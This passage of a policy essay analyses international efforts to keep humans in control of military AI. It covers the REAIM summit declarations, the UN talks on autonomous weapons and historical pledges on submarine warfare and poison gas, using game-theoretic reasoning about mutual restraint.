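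In a clause on nuclear weapons, the Blueprint's endorsers adopted the three Western powers' 2022 formula and called human control "especially crucial". The clause ends by preserving the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, which may have reassured governments like those that had objected to the nuclear clause in the US declaration. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons but had not joined the three Western powers' promise, endorsed the Blueprint along with all three, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024).

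The Pathways to Action, the text from the A Coruña summit, drops the nuclear clause and all mention of "human control", but it has the most detail on procedure of the three texts. Its endorsers invited states to keep audit trails, test each system against the uses they have defined for it, conduct legal reviews and appoint a senior official to coordinate responsible AI. They also encouraged voluntary confidence-building measures, such as sharing national policies, visiting each other's centres of excellence and considering arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

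The endorsers agreed that decision support for the use of force should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", which is clearer than anything on decision support in the Blueprint. But this rule covers only advice to a decision-maker, not autonomous weapon systems. For everything else, the degree of human involvement should be "appropriate" given the setting, the technology, the operators' training and fatigue, and the risks and benefits, and each state judges for itself what is appropriate.

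The Pathways also encourages clear chains of command, so that investigators can establish who was responsible for an operation. This would help to assign blame after an unlawful attack, but it would not make anyone in the chain better able to refuse the order beforehand. A force could remove most of the people who can now refuse such orders and still fully document the change.

No government has repudiated the Seoul clause, and the drafters in A Coruña described their work as building on both earlier texts. The governments that accepted the nuclear wording in 2024 are therefore still on record, although they did not repeat it in A Coruña.

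### How far support fell

Sources count the early endorsers differently. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023), the Dutch foreign minister said that more than 60 had endorsed at The Hague on the day. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 a month later, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. South Korea's foreign ministry counted 61 for Seoul. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an expert commission that the Dutch government launched at the Hague summit, gives 58 for The Hague and 63 for Seoul.

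In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration before the summit closed (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Reuters). The number reached 40 by late February and then 45, the total listed in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

The share of participants who signed fell from each summit to the next. Courthouse News reported that twenty countries had attended in The Hague without signing by the close, so about three-quarters of those present had signed. In Seoul, where AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) put attendance at nearly 100 countries, the share was a little over 60 percent. In A Coruña it was 41 percent at the close, and it is now 53 percent if every late endorser attended. The share therefore fell more steeply than the totals suggest, though the late signatures show that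 some governments were slow to sign rather than opposed.

### Official reasons and outside explanations

Waldersee's report includes no public explanation from Washington or Beijing for its refusal. The closest thing to an official Chinese explanation is a foreign ministry summary of what China's delegate, Li Chijiang, told the summit. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates it. Li wanted the United Nations to play its due role and governance to rest on broad consensus. Beijing had also recommended working through the UN in 2023, but signed the Call to Action anyway. Li also said that countries should make sure relevant weapon systems "always remain under human control", which is stricter than anything in the text his government declined.

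The nuclear clause may have contributed to China's refusal in Seoul, an explanation that seemed stronger after Beijing accepted the narrower Lima sentence. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported both the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons and China's absence from it. The A Coruña summit provided a rough test of this explanation, because its text had no nuclear clause and China still stayed out. By 2026, Beijing must have had some other objection, whether to the forum, the other signatories or the rest of the text.

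Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, gave other reasons, which Geopolitechs sets out separately from the ministry's statement. Jin wrote that China doubted vague phrases such as "responsible use", feared that the framework would entrench Western technological dominance, and needed room to develop its own military AI while it caught up. These reasons are hard to reconcile, because a text too vague to mean much would hardly stop China from catching up. Jin may have been describing a general distrust of Western rules rather than an objection to particular paragraphs.

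Jin, a Chinese journalist, interpreted the American refusal as a sign that the United States wanted to protect its technological lead, keep its options open on autonomous weapons and write rules only with like-minded countries. Part of this interpretation describes a refusal of "binding" rules, but the Pathways contained none. The interpretation is consistent with the Trump administration's rejection, at the UN four months earlier, of attempts by international bodies to govern AI.

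Smaller countries had their own reasons. Several delegates and attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and doubt about the future of their relationship, had made some governments reluctant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text.

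The list of endorsers partly supports the delegates' account. It includes 24 of NATO's 32 members. The United States is among the eight that did not sign, as are Poland and the three Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia and had reason not to take a different position from Washington. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both signed.

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary by Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu for the Singaporean international studies school RSIS, also cites the dispute over Greenland and the loss of momentum after Spain postponed the summit from 2025. It rejects the suggestion that new UN resolutions on military AI drew states away. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored those resolutions too, and meant them to carry ideas from the summits to more countries.

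### Testing the "prisoner's dilemma"

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". As Waldersee reported it, they are caught between adopting responsible restrictions and not wanting to limit themselves if their adversaries do not. Jin used the same term for the fear that rivals would break their promises or "free-ride" on others' restraint.

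The fear that Brekelmans and Jin describe could fit a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which a rival's signature cannot help, but it could equally fit an assurance problem. With the payoffs used earlier, a state in an assurance problem does better to show restraint if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. A signature might help to produce that confidence, so it matters which endorsers had a rival that also signed.

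Very few pairs of rivals both signed. Greece and Türkiye did, as did Cyprus, whose northern part Turkish troops have occupied since 1974. Armenia and Türkiye, long hostile neighbours, also both signed. But Pakistan signed without India, Ukraine without Russia, South Korea without North Korea, and Armenia without Azerbaijan, the country it has fought most recently. Japan and the Philippines, which both have maritime disputes with China, signed without China.

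Ukraine is the most informative case because it is at war. Suppose its government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Russia will keep human approval of attacks. Restraint is then worth 1 to Ukraine (10 × 0.1), while automation is worth 4.4 if this is an assurance problem and 4.8 if it is a prisoner's dilemma. On these numbers, Ukraine should refuse any text that requires it to give up automation. It signed the Pathways, probably because the document does not require this. A Ukrainian drone that finishes its attack after losing the pilot's signal can comply if the government judges that degree of human involvement appropriate.

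The same looseness limits what Greece and Türkiye can learn from each other. Türkiye is a major producer of armed drones. Even if a Greek officer knew for certain that Turkish forces were following every paragraph, the officer would still not know whether a person had to approve each Turkish drone strike. Türkiye's signature shows some interest in the subject, so the officer might raise their estimate of Turkish restraint a little, but would have no good reason to raise it from one-half to above two-thirds.

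Brekelmans said that Russia and China were moving very fast, which made it urgent both to develop military AI and to keep working on its responsible use. He did not conclude that governments should wait for their rivals. His case is good for testing, training and legal review, which are worth doing whatever the enemy does. The dilemma arises over human approval, but the Pathways leaves each state free to decide on that, so endorsing it did not expose anyone to the risk he described.

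### What the Global Commission recommended

In 2023 the Dutch government launched the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body chaired by Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister. Its report, published five months before the A Coruña summit, made five core recommendations. Harjani and Liu found two of them in the Pathways: basing military AI on ethical principles and international law, and adopting national policies that guarantee human responsibility through training and testing. Governments left out the other three.

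One of these was an agreement "at a legally binding level" that the decision to authorise nuclear weapons should remain under human control. Michael Horowitz, a commissioner who directs Perry World House, stressed the need for such an agreement at a UN event on the report, according to UNODA's *Responsible by Design*. The commission's explanation is less firm than its headline, because it would also accept "national policy declarations", which usually bind nobody outside the country that makes them. Like the Lima sentence, the proposal covers only the decision to authorise use, so it would have made a narrow promise legally binding without widening it.

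Harjani and Liu were not surprised by the omission. They argue that nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals, and note that all of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. This explains why governments rejected a treaty, but it explains less well why the 2026 text lacked even a voluntary sentence on the subject, since four nuclear-armed states had endorsed a broad one in Seoul. The drafters may have removed the subject to attract more signatures, as the United States did when it revised its own declaration in 2023, but the 2026 text did not attract more.

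The commission also wanted a permanent dialogue on military AI among states, companies and civil society, and a central network of experts to spread knowledge. Harjani and Liu attribute both omissions to the cost of sustaining new institutions. A permanent dialogue would have been the most useful of the three for reciprocal restraint, because states that meet regularly can ask each other what "appropriate" involvement means in practice. Without a permanent dialogue, each summit host has to rebuild the process.

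### Norms without the great powers

Supporters see the summits as a way for middle powers to build a norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave, while the strongest states stay away. Harjani (2026) notes in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* that governments from several regions have kept the series going and that the related UN resolutions passed with overwhelming support. Harjani thinks the summits can reach agreement on technical matters that the UN General Assembly handles poorly, such as the effect of AI on military decision-making. Three of the remaining endorsers, Ukraine, Türkiye and South Korea, build or use advanced drones, so a norm among them could affect real weapons.

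Harjani and Liu nevertheless treat endorsements as a measure of how willing states are to limit military AI, and they find the fall worrying. But endorsements are a crude measure. Support dropped while the wording on force became weaker, the opposite of what one would expect if states were refusing because the promises on force had become too hard to keep. Afina's explanation could still be right about the new detail on procedure. But much of the decline probably reflects quarrels between governments, and it is weak evidence of whether they want people to control weapons.

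The decision by the United States and China to stay out in A Coruña counts against the summits as a source of reciprocal pledges. A promise among the Netherlands, Kenya and Chile gives Washington no information about what Beijing will do. The United States and China have since dealt with the subject between themselves, and Lawder and Chiacu reported an understanding on human involvement in major operations nine months after A Coruña. Supporters can cite this as a sign that the idea has spread. However, American officials had been pressing Beijing on nuclear decisions well before Seoul, and there is no public evidence that the summits influenced either bilateral understanding. The two powers seem willing to make a vague promise to each other that they will not make at a summit of 85 countries.

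UNIDIR's director said REAIM had reached an "inflection point" and needed to fit better with the growing number of UN processes (UNIDIR, 2026). When Harjani and Liu wrote in February, nobody had agreed to host another summit. On 19 June Kenya announced that it would host the fourth summit, the first in Africa, in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027 (Kenya Ministry of Defence, *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027*, 2026). The plan still stood in October, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026).

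Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, wants the Nairobi meeting to focus on carrying out existing commitments, and on training and institutions. Harjani would go further and stop treating a new outcome document as the main goal. He proposes working groups like those that briefly met under the US declaration, a permanent forum for companies, and more regional consultations. This would avoid another summit being judged by how many governments did not sign, and the working groups might produce the definitions that the three texts lack. But unless one of those groups takes up human control of force, the 2026 wording would still stand, and it lets each government decide how much control is enough.

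## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and nuclear command

China's delegate told the A Coruña summit that the United Nations should play its due role in governing military AI. The UN already has a forum on autonomous weapons. Its members include the United States, China and Russia, although the Dutch had not invited Russia to the summit in The Hague. Any of the three can block the forum's decisions. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, the members agreed to draw up an "instrument" on these weapons by 2028, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding.

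### A convention in which one objection is enough

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its rules are in five protocols on particular weapons or hazards, such as mines and blinding lasers, and each state chooses which protocols to join. The newest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text that all the others want, and the convention has no inspectors.

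Member states first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013. By 2021, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they had proposed options ranging from a binding treaty to a political declaration to no new legal measures. From 2024 a group of government experts, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met for ten days a year. Their mandate, reprinted by the United Nations (2025), was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so they had to draft parts of an agreement without knowing whether it would be a treaty.

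That made it hard to agree even on single verbs. On the last Thursday of the talks, In den Bosch deleted a paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. His explanation is in the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus the next day, 4 September 2026.

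### What the September text requires of people

The report contains the group's first agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In den Bosch told delegates on 4 September that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its makers designed it to do, according to the United Nations transcript. On that reading, the definition covers a drone that can complete an attack alone, even if standing procedure requires its operator to approve each strike.

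He also partly answered a question the Pentagon has left open, which is how narrowly an operator must define a "specific group of targets". The group can be a particular formation that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified, but not a category within which the machine decides what to hit. An officer who sends drones after a tank column that scouts saw has chosen the targets, but one who sends them after any tank in the valley has launched an autonomous weapon system.

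The provisions on human control became weaker during the summer. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, described the July draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft required human judgement and control, listed four measures for exercising them, and required weapons' targeting functions to be adequately predictable and reliable.

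On the last day, American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed, the Washington Post found. One was a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays the Post's report. Xinhua's 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, adds that requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation and for ethical considerations were also removed. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, nearly twice as many people as most delegations had, and smaller delegations struggled to follow the edits.

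The text still requires control and human judgement to keep attacks within the law. In den Bosch said it also specifies how people exercise them, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a preparatory meeting held the following week. Italy's delegate said there that people may exercise control directly or indirectly. Turkey had stated for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. It also held that a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand.

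This ties human control to legal compliance, so a state could argue that a machine that obeys the law better than a tired officer needs less supervision. Russia's delegate came close to this argument at the preparatory meeting, saying that autonomous weapons have big advantages for reducing harm and that each state should decide what form human control takes. As with the US declaration, a rival could remove the approval step and still claim to comply.

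The Red Cross had asked for two firmer rules, neither of which is in the adopted text. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other, which had appeared in earlier drafts, would confine these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A warship stays a military object, whereas a bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying commuters when the weapon arrives. Both rules are closer to the simple limits that Schelling thought durable than "human control" is, because an outsider can often see what a weapon hit but not who approved the attack.

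### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

More than 100 states wanted a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate one within a year. Many of the treaty's supporters do not want to ban every autonomous weapon. France and Switzerland, for instance, favour banning some systems and regulating the rest. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the September report incomplete but good enough to start from, and Austria's delegate said much the same.

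The United States preferred guidelines and argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. Russia, India and Turkey supported this position. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) quotes a senior diplomat who said that Washington's position had hardened over six months. The US delegate told the September preparatory meeting that the work would almost certainly need a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. China's position was less clear. Its delegate said in September that China supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not ask for a treaty.

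The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to settle the next mandate. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the wording through the final days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and part of his account comes from informal conversations with delegates, but the Associated Press reported the same outcome.

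| When | Wording on the table | What it would have settled |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | A treaty with a deadline |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | A treaty that mainly spells out existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements | Some legal force |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" an instrument including prohibitions and restrictions | Some content, but not its legal force |
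| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Neither content nor legal force |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference adopted the final version of the text shortly before five in the morning. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", while Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said it amounted to two more years of delay, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

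The new mandate is a small advance on the previous one because the experts must now produce an instrument, not just its elements. But they must do so by consensus, so in 2028 any member can insist that the instrument be voluntary or block it altogether.

### Votes in New York and promises elsewhere

No state can veto a resolution in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. In November 2025 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution asking the convention's members to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". The resolution received 156 votes (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). On 29 October 2026 the committee called on them to "advance to negotiations", by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions, according to Løvold. Support grew as the wording became more demanding, whereas the REAIM summits lost signatures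 as their wording on force became looser.

The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. That included four of the nine nuclear-armed states; the other five, Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against.

The General Assembly also passed a resolution in 2025 on AI and nuclear weapons. Harjani and Liu noted that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. These included the United States and China, which only a year earlier had both affirmed in Lima that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US position is more striking because US policy requires more human control than the Lima statement does.

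A government can agree with a principle and still vote against a resolution because of its other clauses, its sponsors or the forum, so a US vote against a resolution does not mean that the United States plans to automate its launch decision. The Trump administration also objects to international bodies governing AI. In Lima, the United States obtained a pledge from China in return for its own, whereas a General Assembly resolution adds the views of many countries that have no nuclear weapons to restrain and exposes those that do to criticism.

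The votes on conventional weapons are more revealing, because American policy in that area is changing. According to 谭, several of the clauses that the United States helped to delete in September resembled provisions of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In June, Trump had ordered a revision of that directive within 90 days, a deadline that fell in the last week of the Geneva talks. The administration had not published a new version by late September. A government that meant to keep the old rules would have lost little by accepting similar language at the UN. Officials may simply have wanted to keep their options open, but a rival would need to know that too.

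On 19 November Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and by that evening delegates in Geneva had put square brackets, which mark disputed text, around every operative part of the treaty mandate. The next day Bessent announced the understanding on major military operations. The American positions are compatible, because an operation launched with one person involved can still use weapons that select their own targets. Anyone who heard only the announcement might expect the United States to accept much more than it did in Geneva.

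China's statements and conduct differ less openly. It accepted the Lima sentence, told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control, and did not vote against negotiations in October. But it has not had to show whether it would sign a strict treaty, because Russian and American objections kept one from being considered.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference

Nuclear command also came up at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons and the five recognised nuclear powers have undertaken to pursue disarmament. Review conferences are normally held every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. Governments proposed language on AI for the 2026 document, but the conference ended without agreement, as the previous two had, so the proposals are not an agreed common position.

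Only each country's own report remains, such as the American promise of a human in the loop and Russia's looser reference to human judgment. Neither government made its promise conditional on the other's or asked the other to match it, and the wording differs enough that the two countries might not be promising the same thing.

### What legal force would add

Without inspectors, a treaty can deter cheating only if someone discovers a breach by other means, such as intelligence, a leak or a captured weapon. Suppose automation is a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, so the expected penalty must exceed 2 to deter a breach. Suppose also that the penalty for an exposed breach is 3 for a political commitment and 9 for a treaty, because breaking a treaty damages a state's reputation more and gives other states clearer grounds for retaliation.

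If a state gains 2 units by cheating, and the penalty for being exposed is 3 units under a political commitment and 9 under a treaty, the political commitment deters cheating only when the chance of exposure is above two-thirds (3 × 2/3 = 2). The treaty deters it when the chance is above two-ninths, or about 22 percent. At 10 percent neither works, and at 80 percent both do. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the penalty for breaching a treaty is larger. Legal force matters most when a breach is neither easy nor almost impossible to discover. A missing approval step in a drone's software may well be almost impossible to discover.

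A treaty also works inside the state that signs it, where people can see things that a rival cannot. If national law prohibits weapons from choosing human targets, an order to use one that way is unlawful, and a pilot, programmer or legal adviser has grounds to refuse. A political promise alone does not make the order unlawful. Legal force could therefore restore part of the distributed human veto, but only where people can refuse safely and courts are independent. A government that trusts its own lawyers more than its rival's may conclude that the treaty would restrain only its own side, in which case legal force increases the fear of being exploited.

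Law also changes slowly, which helps with training. Armed forces write legal rules into manuals, exercises and purchasing requirements, and a new government cannot drop those rules as quietly as the Trump administration dropped the meetings under the US declaration. A state can leave the convention or any of its protocols, but it must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the fighting is over. A rival would at least have a year to prepare, unless the state cheated without leaving.

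Other states may also learn more from a legally binding promise than from a declaration that a government can sign without giving anything up. Russia argued over one verb until half past three in the morning, which suggests that it thinks it would have to give something up under binding rules. Turkey made a point of recording that accepting the September text did not make the text's provisions customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. If Russia ratified a protocol after such resistance, its neighbours could reasonably expect more restraint from it, though not much more while nobody could check its compliance.

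But a treaty's content matters more than its form. By the Thursday of the conference, the draft mandate described a protocol that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. Making such a protocol binding would add little to soldiers' existing duties. A political promise that a person must approve every attack on people would do more to relieve competitive pressure, if rivals believed it. Governments that insist on both legal force and consensus will probably get weaker rules, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

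### A treaty without the strongest armies

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the convention, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. They could then write stricter rules, because no opponent would have a veto. At the September meeting, South Africa, South Korea and India warned against splitting the talks in this way, and the South Korean delegate stressed the need to include all major states.

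How much it matters to leave them out depends on what the treaty is for. As with the REAIM texts, Ukraine and Japan would learn nothing about Russian or Chinese drones from a treaty that Russia and China had not joined. If the treaty is meant to relieve the pressure to match a rival, the convention's consensus rule has an advantage that campaigners rarely mention, because anything the convention adopted would have the agreement of the states that fear each other most.

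A treaty that only some states join could still affect the weapons its members buy, build and allow on their soil. If several American allies outlawed autonomous weapons that target people, the Pentagon might have to keep such weapons out of joint operations with those allies or away from their bases. That would constrain the United States without its consent while leaving Russia and China unaffected, and Washington would see the imbalance as a reason to press allies not to join.

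In September, the US delegate to the convention proposed that states voluntarily describe how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons, and called this a confidence-building measure. India suggested something similar. States could exchange these descriptions whether or not the 2028 instrument is binding. The exchanges would be most useful if governments explained when a person can still stop an attack, but armed forces are least willing to share that kind of detail.

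## Earlier pledges of restraint made without inspection

States have often promised to hold back in war without letting anyone inspect their forces. The four promises in the table limited submarine attacks, poison gas, short-range nuclear weapons and the aiming of long-range missiles.

| Pledge | Cost of keeping it | What a rival could see | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | Surprise, time and the submarine's safety | Most sinkings | Collapsed in Europe within a year of war, and in the Pacific within hours |
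| Geneva Protocol on gas, 1925 | Small for armies on the move | Any large attack | Held between the main European enemies, failed in Ethiopia and China |
| Withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, 1991–92 | Small for the United States, growing for Russia | Some movements, no reliable count of warheads | Deep cuts, then a dispute |
| Promises not to aim missiles, 1994 and 1998 | Seconds | Nothing | No proven breach, and no means of proving one |

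### Submarines and merchant ships

In February 1917 Germany ordered its submarines to sink merchant ships around Britain without warning, which helped bring the United States into the First World War. The naval powers later tried to outlaw the practice in Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 22 April 1930 (reprinted by lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database). Under the article, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety. The only exceptions were ships that persistently refused to stop or that resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another vessel was near enough to protect the people in them in the sea and weather at the time.

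Most of the treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no time limit, as *Submarine and Place of Safety* explains. On 6 November 1936 eleven governments, including the United States, Britain and Japan, signed a document inviting all other states to accept the same rules, according to LexFind, a Swiss legal database. Germany joined on 23 November. A 1937 newspaper in the New Zealand archive Papers Past recalled that this had "attracted considerable attention", given Germany's record. The UK government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* shows that Afghanistan, Austria and Czechoslovakia joined in 1937, though their signatures meant less because none of them had a coast.

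The rule put submarines at a disadvantage because they depend on staying out of sight. To comply, a captain had to surface, order the ship to stop, examine its papers and wait while its crew moved to safety. One hit from a small gun could leave a surfaced submarine unable to dive. Germany's most common type in the Atlantic carried about 44 men and had no room for another 40 people. The U.S. Naval Institute published an article in 1932 noting that an ordinary submarine could not, by itself, provide a place of safety on the open sea, so a captain who obeyed the rule in mid-ocean usually had to let the ship go.

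On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. The captain said he had mistaken it for an armed ship. He had acted against his orders, which at that stage were to follow the rules. Nobody could hide the sinking, but the German government denied responsibility and blamed the British, and the German navy falsified the submarine's log.

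Germany then gradually abandoned its restraint. Britain armed its merchant ships, told them to report submarines by radio and, from October, encouraged them to ram submarines. These were reasonable defences, but they made it more dangerous for submarines to surface and let Germany argue that the ships had become part of the British navy. By the end of 1939 German captains had orders to rescue no one and could attack without warning in a growing area of sea. On 17 August 1940 Germany declared a total blockade of the British Isles, and its submarines sank ships there on sight, including neutral ones.

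The United States abandoned the rule faster. On 7 December 1941, hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the US Navy's chief of operations, ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan, without waiting to see how Japanese submarines would treat American merchant crews. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost in the war.

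After the war the Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarines, had violated the 1936 rules. It did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had stated that the United States had fought the same way from its first day in the Pacific war. The rules are still in force, with 53 parties, according to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936*.

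Retaliation in kind did little to protect the rule because in both cases the side that abandoned it could expect to do far more damage than it would suffer. Britain and Japan were islands that depended on imports. The British navy had driven most German merchant ships off the oceans early in the war, so Germany had few left to lose, and Japan's submarines concentrated on warships.

In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro gives more weight to what each armed service had prepared to do. German submarine officers had trained to attack trade and pressed their government to loosen the limits. British admirals saw submarines mainly as support for the battle fleet and had less interest in attacking trade. Legro's explanation is compatible with the one about exposure, but it implies that a government's promise may depend on whether its own officers believe in the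 forbidden method.

A promise to keep a person in the decision is more like the submarine rule than like the other three pledges. Both add a step before the use of force, which takes time and gives the enemy an opening. The enemy can also make that step riskier. Britain made surfacing more dangerous by arming its merchant ships, and an army can make waiting for an operator's approval riskier by jamming radio links. A commander facing jamming could argue, as German officers did about the submarine rule, that the enemy had made the procedure impossible.

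A pledge on human approval would be easier to keep than the submarine rule, because a captain who followed that rule risked his whole crew, whereas a force that waits for approval may lose only an uncrewed weapon. However, breaches would be harder to detect. The wreck left by a drone looks the same whether or not a person approved the attack, while survivors in lifeboats could testify that a submarine had given no warning. The submarine rule failed even though its breaches were visible.

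### Poison gas

Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. On 17 June 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol (*Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other...*). The signatories declared that world opinion had "justly condemned" gas in war, agreed not to use it against one another, and extended the ban to bacteriological weapons.

Under the 1925 Geneva Protocol, states could still make and store gas, and the treaty has no verification mechanism, as NTI notes. Many governments added reservations when they joined. According to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), a typical reservation freed the state from the ban in dealing with any country that had not joined, and with any enemy that broke the ban or whose allies did. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all made such reservations. NTI concludes that these reservations turned the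 treaty into a promise not to use gas first. The United States and Japan signed the treaty but did not ratify it until the 1970s.

Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union all entered the Second World War with gas or the means to make it, and none of them used it on a large scale against the others. Most historians give fear of retaliation as a main reason. In May 1942 Winston Churchill announced that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it from the air against German military targets on the largest possible scale. Franklin Roosevelt promised in June 1943 that the United States would not use gas first but would retaliate in full.

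German chemists had even developed nerve agents that the Allies lacked, tabun and sarin, which are far deadlier than the gases of the First World War. When Hitler asked about them in 1943, the industrial chemist Otto Ambros told him that the Allies could probably make them too. Ambros was wrong, but his mistake made Allied retaliation look worse than it would have been.

Gas also had limited military value. It contaminates ground that an attacker wants to cross, and in 1939–41 German armies depended on moving quickly. They also relied on hundreds of thousands of horses, which are hard to protect from gas. Troops with masks and training suffered much less than the unprepared soldiers of 1915. By the time Germany was retreating and might have gained more from gas, Allied bombers could have retaliated against any German city.

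The promise alone is a weaker explanation for why Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. In 1940 British commanders planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on British beaches, which would have been first use against a country that had joined the Protocol. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study the use of gas against Germany. They advised against it because they expected it to bring little advantage and to provoke German retaliation. However, the political scientist Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the long campaign against gas still mattered, because it set gas apart from other weapons and discouraged armies from preparing to use it. An army gains less from a weapon it has not prepared to use, so the stigma may partly explain why gas had little military value.

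The cases in which states did use gas support the retaliation explanation. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, although both countries had joined the Protocol. Japan used gas repeatedly in its war in China, which began in 1937. Neither Ethiopia nor China could reply in kind. Germany did not use gas against British and American troops, but it murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers. Moral objections to gas therefore had little to do with its restraint on the battlefield. In the 1980s Iraq used gas extensively against Iran, though both had been parties to the Protocol for about fifty years.

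Between the main European enemies, enforcement worked without inspectors or a court because a large gas attack is easy to recognise. Doctors can identify mustard burns within a day, so the victim's government could have retaliated within days. A ban on gas also fits Schelling's preference for limits based on a difference of kind, since an army either uses gas or does not.

For a pledge to keep human approval, the equivalent threat is that if one side automates, the other will too. A state that automated in secret might never face that response. The threat is also less frightening than retaliation with gas, which might have killed thousands of people in German cities. A rival that dropped its own approval step would mainly take away the first state's advantage. In the payoff example at the start, that loss deters cheating only if a government expects the rivalry to last.

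Hitler did not know what gases the Allies had, and the possibility that they were very deadly gave him a reason to hold back. By contrast, a general who does not know how far a rival has automated has a reason to automate, in case the rival is ahead.

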